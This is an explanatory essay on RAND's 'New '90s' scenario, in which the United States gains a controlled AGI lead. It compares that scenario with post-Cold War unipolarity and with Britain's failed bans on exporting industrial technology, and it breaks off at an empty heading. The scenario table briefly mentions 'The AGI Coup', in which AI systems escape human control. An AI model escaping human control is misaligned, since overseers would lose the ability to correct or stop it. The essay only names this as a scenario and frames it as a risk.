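# The "New '90s" Scenario: Centralised AGI Development and a Dominant United States

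## The scenario and what it assumes

"The New '90s" is a scenario about world politics after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organisation, published it in July 2025 as one of eight scenarios for how AGI could change the balance of power among states. In this scenario, American companies develop AGI under close government control, more than a year ahead of other countries, and the US government decides who gets access. The name refers to the decade after the Cold War, when the United States was far more powerful than any other state, a condition political scientists call unipolarity.

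Although RAND does not offer the scenario as a forecast, it deserves close attention because it combines three claims that people usually debate separately: that a country could gain a large lead in AI, that the lead would last, and that it would give that country power over everyone else. Some people hope for this outcome and others fear it.

### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI vary. The one above comes from Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, the report that contains the New '90s scenario. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define AGI as a system that equals or surpasses humans on "all or almost all" cognitive tasks. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, an introduction to RAND's wider research programme on the subject, define it as human-level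 or better cognition "across a wide variety of tasks". These differences matter in a scenario about which country leads, because definitions this loose could allow two countries to each claim they reached AGI first.

Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, at which AI far outperforms humans in every field. Many people in the industry expect an intelligence explosion before that stage, with rapid, self-reinforcing progress as AI improves its successors.

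Building such systems takes compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, mostly in the form of specialised chips in data centres. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A rival that cannot copy them can instead question the finished model and train its own system on the answers, which is called distillation. Having the model is of little help to its owner without alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.

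The lag is the number of months between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. Fast followers accept a lag on purpose, letting others make the breakthroughs and then copying them quickly. Centralised development means that one actor or a small coalition leads the work on AGI. It can occur among states or within a state, and either can exist without the other. In centralisation among states, one state is far ahead of all others, though its own companies may still compete fiercely. In centralisation within a state, the government combines those companies into a single project.

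An offence-dominant technology helps attackers more than defenders. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets the threshold at the point where a leader could maintain its advantage indefinitely.

A state with a second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons even after absorbing a first strike, so a rival with better drones and hackers still cannot dictate terms to it. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to make a credible threat of retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent survives,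 from a "strategic monopoly", in which the adversaries lose that deterrent too and their survival depends on the leader's discretion.

### How RAND arrived at eight futures

Seven researchers wrote the RAND report, which RAND funded from gifts and its own income. They assumed that AGI is possible and will be transformative, and asked what the transformation might look like.

The scenario draws on assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when extrapolating from trends was no longer a safe way to plan. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes five steps. Planners first identify the important assumptions in an existing plan, meaning assertions about the future whose failure would force significant changes in the plan. Next they ask which of these could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers. For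 each vulnerable assumption, they then define signposts (events or thresholds that clearly show its vulnerability changing), shaping actions to protect it or make it fail, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. To work out the hedging actions, Dewar and colleagues recommend inventing a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed, and exploring it.

Pavel and colleagues use only part of this method, and they use it in reverse. They start from an imagined world, rather than an existing plan to protect, and ask what that world would need to come about. For the New '90s they list assumptions but set no thresholds to watch for and propose no hedges. Readers can use the resulting checklist to see what must hold, but not to judge how likely that is.

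The material came from academic papers, from statements by companies, journalists and technologists, and from 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. The interviews tested earlier drafts of the scenarios, which did not include the New '90s. The experts saw a shorter list, divided into "Governance Wins" and "Governance Loses". The closest scenario to the New '90s was "The SuperAGIPower", listed under "Governance Loses", in which one country or alliance harnesses AGI, somehow protects itself, and leaves the others "out in the AGI cold".

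The published version splits that idea by nationality. The scenario is in the column where AGI empowers the United States if the dominant power is American, and in the column for adversaries if it is Chinese. The draft treated one country's monopoly as a failure of governance whichever country held it, while the final grid classifies outcomes only by whose power increased. The interviewers also asked what would probably follow if the US government took control of AI development as it once did with nuclear technology. The answers would be directly relevant to the New '90s, but Pavel and colleagues summarise the interviews by theme and do not say how many people gave each answer.

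Each of the eight scenarios is defined by how centralised AGI development is and how AGI changes the power of the United States and its adversaries.

| | AGI empowers the United States | AGI empowers US adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
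| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The lower row mixes different kinds of actor. In the New '90s, the "one actor" is a state with many companies inside it, so the centralisation is mainly among states. In The AGI Coup, where AI systems escape human control, a few rich companies race one another, and no single state or project is in charge. Pavel and colleagues concede that the two questions are not independent. Export controls on chips can centralise development, and a technical breakthrough that makes training cheap can undo that effect.

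The columns measure only relative national power, so a scenario can count as a success for the United States even if it leaves most of the world worse off or makes an accident more likely. A fifth outcome, in which AGI strengthens both the United States and its adversaries against everybody else, has no column of its own and is counted under the first two.

The report acknowledges that its scenarios are not predictions. It chose them for the size of their effects, regardless of their probability, arguing that policymakers should also prepare for unlikely events with extreme consequences. It also acknowledges that most of the interviewees were AI experts, so the scenarios may lean towards technical factors and share the experts' blind spots. Its evidence of progress stops in the spring of 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

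### From offence-dominant AI to control of access

The New '90s scenario assumes that AI turns out to be offence-dominant. In cybersecurity, for example, it proves much better at finding vulnerabilities than at fixing them. If every company and foreign government had such a tool, attackers would exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders could fix them. The US government therefore decides to control AI development directly and not to spread the technology widely.

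Much of the scenario depends on this first step, and the evidence for it is mixed. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders can use the same tools. AI agents that find unknown flaws in software let defenders patch them early, and Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one such flaw in 2025. AI may also help to rewrite old and vulnerable code in safer forms. In biology, one study they cite finds that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. On this evidence, AI could favour attackers in one field and not in another. The scenario can still hold, because Pavel and colleagues write of "perceived necessity", which requires only that officials believe AI favours attackers, whether or not it does.

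In the scenario, the US government and private companies produce advanced chips at scale and build large data centres, which American firms use to develop and deploy AGI. Policymakers and companies also find ways to manage the social disruption, deploy AGI safely and keep the US government from being weakened, but the vignette does not name any of these policies.

Other countries are more than a year behind the United States in creating AGI and years behind in putting it to use. Pavel and colleagues give three examples of possible reasons. American export controls might stop China from amassing enough compute, strict cybersecurity at American laboratories might prevent theft, or foreign developers might fail to find a technical route that needs less compute.

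The second, longer delay is the odd one. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), an earlier RAND paper, reported a consensus among the experts RAND consulted that China was unlikely to make the major breakthroughs but could do better than the United States at integrating AI into its workflows, weapons and systems. In the New '90s, China's disadvantage instead grows once AGI has been invented and integration begins. That is possible, for instance if China lacks the chips both to train AGI and to run it, but the vignette does not state the reason.

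Meanwhile, American AGI speeds up research in materials science, biology and additive manufacturing. The discoveries bring massive economic growth and compounding military benefits, and Washington's influence grows with them. By the end of the scenario, the United States controls the most advanced AGI and decides who can use it and how to distribute its benefits.

AI research is not among the fields that speed up in the New '90s, though it is in the AGI Coup. If AI also improved its successors in the New '90s, a one-year lead could grow much longer. Without that feedback loop, the American advantage depends on what the country manages to do in its year ahead.

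### Six conditions

The vignette and the assumptions that Pavel and colleagues attach to it amount to six conditions: a lasting lag, state control at home, independence from foreign suppliers, successful alignment, rivals who cannot challenge American leadership, and a state whose legitimacy survives the upheaval.

The lag has to last because everything Washington gains from its position depends on others not having the same thing. Pavel and colleagues are unsure about this. In their coalition scenario, they write that being a fast follower might be enough to get the benefits of AI, but also that a follower without sufficient compute might never catch up. RAND returned to the problem in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), which offers a framework for distinguishing temporary first-mover gains from self-reinforcing advantages.

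Outside RAND, the disagreement is mostly about how large a lead is enough. The AI analyst Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, thinks a lead of a few months could plausibly be decisive during an intelligence explosion, since months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's systems but still give no decisive advantage over one whose AI was slightly behind, and that military strength would still depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones. The paper also argues that current cybersecurity cannot stop a determined state from stealing a model. If that remains true, a lead of more than a year can shrink to the time it takes to copy a file and find the chips to run it.

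State control at home is the vaguest of the six. The vignette opens with companies leading the way in an "unprecedentedly close partnership" with the government. Two sentences later the government directly controls development, yet in the conclusion Pavel and colleagues cite the scenario as an example of a close public-private partnership. The two arrangements differ because a partnership can leave ownership, hiring and product decisions with the firms, while direct control may take them all away.

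RAND's 2023 paper described a blunter version, "U.S. Government Takeover", in which fear of catastrophe leads the US government to seize AI development, perhaps together with allies. Through nationalisation and comprehensive regulation, it gains a monopoly over computing resources, data centres, advanced algorithms and talent, which it shares only with select partners such as the United Kingdom. Pavel and colleagues warned that other governments, afraid of being left behind, could start their own programmes and set off an arms race, and that the economies of countries that failed to keep up would suffer. The New '90s also has a strong state, but it leaves out the arms race and describes the countries left behind only as trailing actors.

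There is also a clear tension over who gets to hold the technology. The government has opted against widespread diffusion, yet the new data centres allow "small and large companies alike" to develop and deploy AGI. Perhaps the restriction applies only abroad, but the government restricted AGI because it favours attackers and because ubiquitous use could destabilise institutions, and both risks exist at home too. Each additional American firm that holds the weights also gives rivals another place to steal them from. Guarded access would ease the problem, with the state or a few laboratories keeping the weights and other firms building products on the model without possessing it. That would let those firms deploy AGI but not really develop it.

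The scenario assumes that the United States is "far less reliant on the rest of the world" for its leadership in AI than in the other scenarios. In the coalition scenario, the United States does not control the semiconductor supply chain alone and needs allies' help to keep adversaries from acquiring what they need. These assumptions do not contradict each other outright, because the United States may have built factories in this scenario that it lacks in the coalition one.

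Making all its own chips would protect the United States from a foreign embargo, but would not stop Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese firms from selling to China. The export controls that might cause the lag therefore need the allies that the scenario otherwise does without. In 2023 the RAND team had been more sceptical still, writing that AI lacks the chokepoints on which nuclear non-proliferation relied.

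Pavel and colleagues give alignment the least space of the scenario's assumptions, only naming success in it as one of the causes of the American advantage. They are more careful elsewhere in the report, where they call the same assumption significant for the coalition scenario and note that researchers still debate whether and how anyone can achieve alignment. In their conclusion, they add that alignment remains difficult even when the geopolitics turn out favourably. Bengio and colleagues, writing half a year later, judged current techniques for managing AI risks to be improving but insufficient.

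The scenario assumes that adversaries are so "disempowered" that they cannot challenge American leadership, but it does not explain how this would happen to a nuclear-armed China. Nuclear weapons do not appear in the New '90s. The scenario could describe either what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call subnuclear dominance or what they call a strategic monopoly, and the two differ enormously in what they would take to achieve and in how a rival would respond. The name suggests subnuclear dominance, the milder of the two, since the United States of the 1990s led a world in which other states kept their nuclear arsenals.

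The scenario also assumes that rivals take no drastic action as the American lead grows. RAND's war scenario, Mushroom Cloud Computing, starts from much the same growing lead, but in it China takes radical action before it is too late. Other RAND researchers have since emphasised that danger. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course it takes, and say explicitly that their strategy is not one for winning a race.

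The scenario's last assumption is that AGI strengthens the American state's legitimacy with its own citizens, or at least does not undermine it, during what would be a very large economic upheaval. The RAND report's own interviews are evidence against this assumption. Virtually all of the 26 interviewees worried that society would not be resilient enough to cope with the changes that even an aligned AGI would bring. They may be wrong, and most of them were experts in AI, not in how states keep or lose public trust.

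RAND attaches no probabilities to any of this, and anyone who did would be guessing. A rough calculation is still a useful check on intuition. If each of the six conditions had a 70 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all six holding would be about 12 per cent. But the conditions affect one another. A government that guards its laboratories well makes the lag last longer, which raises the combined chance. Other interactions lower it. A longer lag gives rivals more reason to act, and tighter control at home may slow the firms that are supposed to spread the benefits and keep the public content.

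### The scenarios on either side

If AI favours neither attackers nor defenders, the outcome can be quite different. In the scenario Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. Defensive uses keep pace with offensive ones, and wide deployment gives society cheap tools against cyberattacks and other abuse, so the US government has less reason to take over AGI development. The government works with allies to keep chips, data and other inputs from its adversaries, and the country's firms, universities and agencies adopt AGI quickly.

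The United States comes out ahead in both scenarios. In one it relies on self-sufficiency and restriction, and in the other on allies and a resilient society, neither of which is secure. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the coalition can fracture, and Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence so far on whether measures to build resilience against AI risks work.

Authoritarian Advantage mirrors the New '90s in the grid, with China as the dominant power, but China gains its dominance differently, and being first to invent AGI hardly matters. China commercialises AGI and works it into society faster than anyone else, then offers surveillance systems, infrastructure and shared compute to countries in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. The United States struggles with disinformation, unemployment and civil unrest, so the condition about legitimacy fails.

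In the neighbouring scenario, the United States also tries to end its reliance on Chinese manufacturing by bringing production home, which slows growth and strains its alliances. Self-reliance therefore helps to weaken the country there, although it lets Washington act from a position of strength in the New '90s. Pavel and colleagues do not reconcile the two. The outcome presumably depends on how far American industry has developed before the break with foreign suppliers, and on whether AGI makes up for the higher costs at home.

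The scenario has two historical analogies, which the paper calls "weaker". One is the American victories in the Second World War and the Cold War, which left the unipolar order of the 1990s. The other is Britain's early lead in the industrial revolution, which enabled it to project power around the world in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The coalition scenario has a closer precedent in the internet, which the United States developed and spread first among its allies, keeping a leading role in governance even after the technology had spread worldwide. Because the United States shared the internet, this precedent doesn't support a scenario in which a country leads by deciding who may have the technology, which leaves only the two weaker analogies.

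## American predominance after the Cold War

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, which left the United States without a rival of comparable strength. Political scientists have argued since 1990 about how long such a position can last and why other states did so little to end it.

### The size of the lead

The columnist Krauthammer (1990), in *The Unipolar Moment*, put the American share of the world economy at between 22 and 26 per cent, roughly where it had been all century except just after the Second World War. In the 1990s, however, the United States pulled ahead of its competitors. According to Ikenberry (2002), in *America Unrivaled*, the American economy grew by 27 per cent between 1990 and 1998, against 15 per cent for the European Union and 9 per cent for Japan. Russia's economy and armed forces declined.

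*American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002) describes the American position at the end of this period. The American economy was about twice the size of Japan's, the next largest. The United States was set to spend more on defence in 2003 than the next fifteen to twenty countries combined, and it spent three times as much on military research as the next six. Its spending on research of all kinds nearly equalled that of the next seven richest countries together. This military power cost 3.5 per cent of GDP, compared with the 5.4 per cent of national output that Krauthammer gave for 1990. The military figures slightly overstate the American lead in the 1990s, because they include an increase of nearly $50 billion after the attacks of September 2001.

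Brooks and Wohlforth found it striking that one country led in every major kind of power at once. Earlier leading states had been either great naval and commercial powers or great land powers. Even in the early Cold War, when most of its economic competitors were in ruins, the United States faced a Soviet army better placed to seize territory in Europe and Asia.

Yet this lead did not let Washington dictate every outcome. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1999 that a truly unipolar power could resolve important international issues alone, and that the United States could not. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that this changed the standard, since unipolarity only means having no peer. They are probably right about what the word means, but Huntington's test is more relevant to the New '90s. A government that decides who may use the world's most powerful technology, and enforces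 that decision, has a kind of control that the United States lacked even at its peak.

### Would other states push back?

Krauthammer wrote before the Soviet Union dissolved, when many people expected power to pass to Japan, Germany or a united Europe. He tested that expectation against the crisis over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. He argued that Germany and Japan were rich enough to matter but avoided a visible role, and that only the United States had the military, diplomatic, political and economic means to be decisive in any conflict anywhere. He expected other powers to equal the United States in "perhaps another generation or so".

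Krauthammer thought the danger was domestic. He argued that foreign commitments were hardly ruining the country, since it had spent almost twice as large a share of its output on defence under President Kennedy. He instead blamed low savings, poor schools and Americans' unwillingness to pay for the living standards they wanted. If Americans wrecked their economy, he warned, unipolarity might last one decade instead of three or four. His timing looks good in retrospect, but the economic collapse never came, and the challenge came from China, which he barely discussed.

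He also argued that the United States should lay down the rules of world order and enforce them. He proposed a new export-control regime, modelled on the Western committee that had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc, to deny advanced technology to small, hostile states such as Iraq. Withholding technology was therefore already being proposed at the start of the unipolar era, but against far weaker targets than the China of the New '90s.

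The political scientist Christopher Layne was much gloomier. In *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), he expected the unipolar world to give way to one with several great powers between 2000 and 2010. He argued that some economies always grow faster than others, so a leading state's margin tends to shrink even if it makes no mistakes. Weaker states also have no higher authority to protect them, and they cannot rely on the leading state's good intentions, because its leaders and interests change while its capabilities remain. They therefore have reason to balance, meaning to build up their own strength or join others against the strongest power. Competition also pushes them to copy whatever made the leading state strong.

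Layne tested this on two earlier periods that he considered unipolar, France after 1660 and Britain after 1860, neither of which lasted more than about fifty years. Louis XIV's ministers built a professional army under central control and reorganised the state's finances to pay for it. England and Habsburg Austria joined coalitions against France and reformed their own administrations along similar lines. By 1713 England, Austria and Russia were all great powers.

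Layne did not think a benign hegemon would avoid the rise of rivals. It protects other countries at little cost to them, which frees their money for productive investment, and its open economy spreads wealth and technology to possible challengers. Attacking a rising challenger might work once, but uneven growth would soon produce another. He expected Japan and Germany to become the new great powers and to acquire nuclear weapons.

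Layne (1997), in *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing*, predicted that American preponderance would last only "perhaps another decade". In 2006 Layne conceded that his prediction had been wrong and gave three reasons. Major powers had felt pressure to align with the United States as well as to resist it. The likely challengers, Russia, China, Germany and Japan, all had internal problems. Finally, it is harder to balance against a state that already dominates than against one that is still rising.

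Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, had argued that the pattern Layne relied on does not hold when the leader is so strong that no state wants to take on the burden of a serious challenge. States could try to combine their strength, but an alliance is a poor substitute for a single state's power, since its members have to agree on strategy and each would rather leave the effort to the others. Secondary powers therefore do better by siding with the leader. On this view, the main threat to unipolarity was that the United States might lose interest and withdraw.

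Geography strengthens the argument. Oceans separate the United States from the other major powers, which makes it hard to attack and makes it look unlikely to annex them. China, Russia, Japan and Germany all have strong neighbours. Brooks and Wohlforth pointed out that if one of these countries armed itself to match the United States, it would alarm its neighbours long before it caught up, and they would help to contain it. Unlike the United States, France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and later the Soviet Union, were centrally located and specialised in seizing land.

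The record of the 1990s favours Wohlforth. Brooks and Wohlforth found that military spending had fallen relative to GDP in most major powers since 1995. They saw the partnership between Russia and China as mainly a way to sell ageing Russian weapons, and thought neither country had committed to making sacrifices to confront the United States. But Wohlforth went too far when he wrote that no state was likely to match the United States in any of the underlying elements of power for "many decades", since China overtook the United States in manufacturing output around 2010.

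Layne's mechanism has held up better than his dates. By 2006 he thought China's rise might be fulfilling his original prediction after all. He described China as "prebalancing", meaning that it was closing the economic and technological gap first so as not to provoke the United States with an early arms build-up. He may be right, but the idea is hard to test because a country that simply wanted to become rich would behave in much the same way for decades.

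### The wars of a unipolar world

Wohlforth thought unipolarity would be peaceful as well as durable, because no other state could hope to win a struggle for leadership. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), the political scientist Nuno Monteiro accepted that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but pointed out that this does not rule out wars with weaker states.

His theory divides the other states into major powers, which can deter the leader, and minor powers, which cannot. He counts every other nuclear-armed state as a major power, from China to North Korea. Most minor powers accommodate the leader, but a few have too much to lose by doing so, often because the leader has allied itself with a regional enemy of theirs. During the Cold War, such a state could look to the other superpower for protection. In a unipolar world there is no other superpower, so it tries to defend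 itself, preferably with nuclear weapons. The leader doesn't want to lose the ability to coerce a hostile state, so it may attack before the weapons are ready.

This can happen even if the leader wants only to preserve the existing order, since other states cannot be sure that it will stay satisfied. A leader that tries to change the order in its own favour makes the problem worse. Withdrawing from the world avoids these wars but leaves regional powers free to fight one another. The United States never tried full withdrawal in the two decades Monteiro studied, so that part of the theory is untested.

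He supported the argument with a count of wars between states:

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two great powers, 1946–1989 | One great power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Such wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

The last column is based on one country and four wars, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. By Monteiro's dates, eleven of the thirteen American war years fall in 2001 or later. In the 1990s the United States was at war in two years out of ten, close to the average for the earlier periods. The later war years may have as much to do with the September 2001 attacks and one administration's choices as with the structure of world politics. Monteiro said the era was too short to test his theory systematically.

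The individual cases are better evidence than the percentages. After the war over Kuwait, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that it would not have happened if Iraq had still had the Soviets as a patron. Two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003, North Korean officials told their American counterparts that North Korea had nuclear weapons. Monteiro also expected Iran to continue its nuclear programme and the United States to use force against it if necessary. American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

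In this theory, the major powers can live with a dominant United States because their survival does not depend on its goodwill. The worry for the New '90s is that AGI could change this. Monteiro thought it unlikely that the leader would become able to destroy every other state's nuclear forces in a first strike, but wrote that this ability might turn unipolarity into hegemony, in which the leader controls how all other states behave abroad. If AGI gave the United States that ability, or if other governments merely believed it soon would, China and Russia could be in the position of Iraq in 1990, except that they would still have their nuclear arsenals while they decided what to do.

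### How the gap narrowed

According to World Bank data, China's economy was about 6 per cent the size of the American economy in 1991 and 13 per cent in 2001, at market exchange rates. It reached about 75 per cent in 2021, then fell to roughly 64 per cent in 2024 as Chinese growth slowed and the dollar stayed strong. Adjusted for price differences between the two countries, China's economy has been the larger since around the mid-2010s.

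The American share of world output hardly changed over the same period, at about 26 per cent in both 1991 and 2024. Even the gap to the second-largest economy has changed less than one might think, because in 1995, when the yen was unusually strong, Japan's economy was more than 70 per cent of the size of America's. But Japan was an ally that relied on American protection and had no nuclear weapons. The comfortable position of the 1990s ended because the second-largest economy was now a rival.

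In 2002, Brooks and Wohlforth expected China's technological, military and geographical disadvantages to remain even if its total output caught up with that of the United States. Half of China's workforce was still in agriculture, most of its weapons were decades old, and in the 1990s the United States had outspent it on technological development by more than twenty to one. They cited a Chinese intelligence projection that in 2020 China would have between a third and a half of American capabilities, or slightly more.

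This has held up better on some measures than on others. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated Chinese military spending in 2024 at $314 billion, a little under a third of the United States' $997 billion. The gap in research spending closed much faster. The US National Science Foundation put American research spending in 2021 at $806 billion and China's at $668 billion. The comparison adjusts for prices, which favours China, but no adjustment would restore the earlier ratio of twenty to one. Geography has changed least, and China still has to deal with wary neighbours such as Japan and India.

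Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argue in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that the world is still unipolar, though they accept that American dominance has become less complete. They say a multipolar system needs at least three roughly matched states at the top, and that India, Japan, Germany and Russia, the candidates for third place, are all far behind the United States and China. This is a convincing argument against multipolarity, but it leaves open whether the world has one pole or two. Their case for one pole depends on China still being well behind in technology and in the ability to use military force far from home.

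A critic in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), an exchange in *Foreign Affairs*, objects that China needs only enough "good enough" technology to influence major decisions, not the best. The country had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and now makes many of the chips the world economy runs on, and it is not clear that a better-equipped United States would win a war against it. The disagreement is about what a technological lead is for. Distant interventions may require equipment nobody else can match, while denying an opponent access to one's own coast takes much less.

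How much a lag of a year or more in AGI would matter depends on the same question. If slightly older systems are good enough for deterrence and economic growth, the leader may be unable to tell China what to do, even with better technology.

### Why the 1990s are an imperfect guide

Wohlforth attributed unipolarity to the disappearance of one of the two superpowers that existed in 1990, the Soviet Union. The United States did not have to overtake anyone, and no government had to decide whether to tolerate its rise. In the New '90s scenario, China would remain a rival, watching the American lead grow for months or years and able to respond at any point.

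Both sides of the old debate agree that stopping a rising power is easier than bringing down an established one. Brooks and Wohlforth knew of several coalitions that had prevented a state from becoming dominant, but of no case in which subordinate states had toppled one that already was. They used this to explain why the United States was safe after 1991. The same history suggests that other states may be able to stop a country that is still trying to gain a new kind of dominance.

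The Soviet collapse also left Russia's nuclear deterrent in place. However weak Russia became, its government had no reason to think the United States could simply conquer it, which made American predominance easier to accept. It is unclear whether the losers in the New '90s would have the same reassurance.

The two cases differ most on trade. The United States of the 1990s kept its economy open, and other countries had much to lose by opposing it. A draft Pentagon plan leaked in 1992 included the aim of discouraging potential competitors, but Layne described the means at the time as mostly inducements. Washington offered Germany and Japan security and a place in an American-led economy so that they would not want to become great powers. The Clinton administration extended some of this approach to China, hoping, in Layne's account, that ties to the global economy would make it behave "responsibly".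 China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and its fastest period of catch-up followed.

In the New '90s scenario, the US government keeps AGI to itself, which closes one channel through which Layne expected an open, benign leader to create its own rivals. But it also removes much of what made other countries content to remain second. An American monopoly on the most valuable technology in the world would give even allies a reason to build their own AGI, and Layne's argument about imitation would apply to them as much as to China. Washington could weaken that incentive by granting generous access, but this would bring back some of the diffusion that the policy was meant to prevent.

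Distance would also do less to reassure other countries. Brooks and Wohlforth thought American power frightened them less because it lay across an ocean and was ill suited to taking their land. An offence-dominant AI that can break into foreign networks can do so at any distance. A challenger's neighbours also might not react to a large data centre as they would to a large army, which would weaken the regional balancing that was supposed to hold China back.

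In the 1990s, the United States led through its navy, its network of alliances and a rich economy of continental size, all of which take decades to copy. China needed about thirty years of exceptional growth to come as close as it has. In the scenario, the United States starts with a lead of a little over a year in a single technology, and it would have to turn that lead into advantages that are equally slow to copy before its rivals caught up.

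## Britain's industrial lead and the American atomic monopoly

American power in the 1990s had many sources, but Britain's industrial lead in the nineteenth century and the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 both began with technology that other countries lacked. Both governments also tried to keep the technology at home, so the two cases are useful tests of the New '90s scenario.

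### The size and length of Britain's lead

Britain, which RAND offers as a parallel, industrialised slowly. According to *Industrialization* (Crafts, 2014), the British economy grew by less than 2 per cent a year until the second quarter of the nineteenth century. Before 1830, steam power added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt patented his steam engine.

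By the mid-nineteenth century, Britain's industrial lead was very large. The Victorian Web estimates that Britain produced perhaps two thirds of the world's coal and half its iron. Crafts puts Britain's share of the world's manufactured exports at 43 per cent in both 1850 and 1875.

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated how Britain's industrial output compared with that of the United States. Crafts reproduces most of his figures for shares of world output, and Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* adds those for 1900.

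| | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, share of world industrial output | 9.5% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% | 13.6% |
| United States, share of world industrial output | 2.5% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% | 32.0% |
| Britain, output per person (Britain in 1900 = 100) | 25 | 64 | 87 | 100 | 115 |
| United States, output per person (same scale) | 14 | 21 | 38 | 69 | 126 |

The length of Britain's lead depends on the measure. China, with its huge population of craft workers, still made about as much as Britain in 1860, and the United States had overtaken Britain by 1900, so Britain was the world's largest manufacturer for only about thirty years. In output per person, it stayed ahead for most of the century, and the United States passed it between 1900 and 1913.

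### The bans on emigration and machine exports

Britain tried hard to keep its industrial methods at home. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. They covered metalworking, clocks, glass, pottery and mining as well as textiles. A 1749 law made it a crime to entice any manufacturing worker abroad. In Ireland, from 1785, anyone who lured away a textile worker faced a £500 fine and a year in prison.

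Skilled workers, tools and designs left Britain anyway. Samuel Slater read in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded an immigrant for building a textile machine, so he left Derbyshire for America and helped to set up a cotton-spinning business in Rhode Island. A cutler named Samuel Mearbeck got out of England with his tools and landed in Boston. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Massachusetts merchant, obtained the design of the power loom in 1810–11, and a few years later his company was weaving cloth near Boston.

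More British engineers and artisans went to the Continent than anywhere else. Bensimon (2023), in *Artisans Abroad*, estimates that about 1,000 crossed the Channel in the whole eighteenth century. According to a newspaper report of evidence to Parliament, quoted in Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, about 16,000 British artisans arrived in France in 1822 and 1823 alone, when the emigration ban was still in force. That number is probably rough, but even a tenth of it would mean that the ban was failing.

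British firms did not always help to enforce the policy. Bensimon describes how the French ironmaster Georges Dufaud came to buy iron in 1817 from the Crawshay family, who owned the largest ironworks in Britain. The Crawshays invited him to visit and showed him every stage of production, although British iron technology was then probably about 35 years ahead of French.

In *Damming the Flood* (1977), Jeremy concludes that the bans became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Parliament legalised the emigration of artisans in 1824 but kept restrictions on many machines until 1843, so for nearly twenty years a mechanic could legally move to France and build a machine that his former employer could not legally sell there. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short essay based on Jeremy's research, mentions that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports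 and could buy insurance against discovery.

Copying was still difficult. Somebody shipped a spinning mule, then one of the most advanced textile machines, to Philadelphia in 1783, but the mechanic who tried to assemble it failed. In 1824 British experts still disagreed before a parliamentary committee about what a foreigner needed to copy a machine. The London engineer Henry Maudslay thought the French could copy the improved machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow replied that a copyist needed a full-size machine, not just a scale model. Jeremy suspects that Maudslay was judging others by his own exceptional workshop.

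A technology can also spread slowly because it is unprofitable abroad, so a long lag does not prove that secrecy worked. Crafts discusses an estimate that a spinning jenny, a simpler machine, earned its buyer 38 per cent a year in England in about 1780, but only 2.5 per cent in France, and that it lost money in India. Many foreign producers may have known about the jenny and reasonably decided not to buy one. Crafts adds that much of the French disadvantage came from the machine's higher price in France. At the English price, it would have earned 24 per cent there despite lower wages. Followers could therefore catch up quickly once someone learned to build the machines cheaply.

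### What outlasted the secrets

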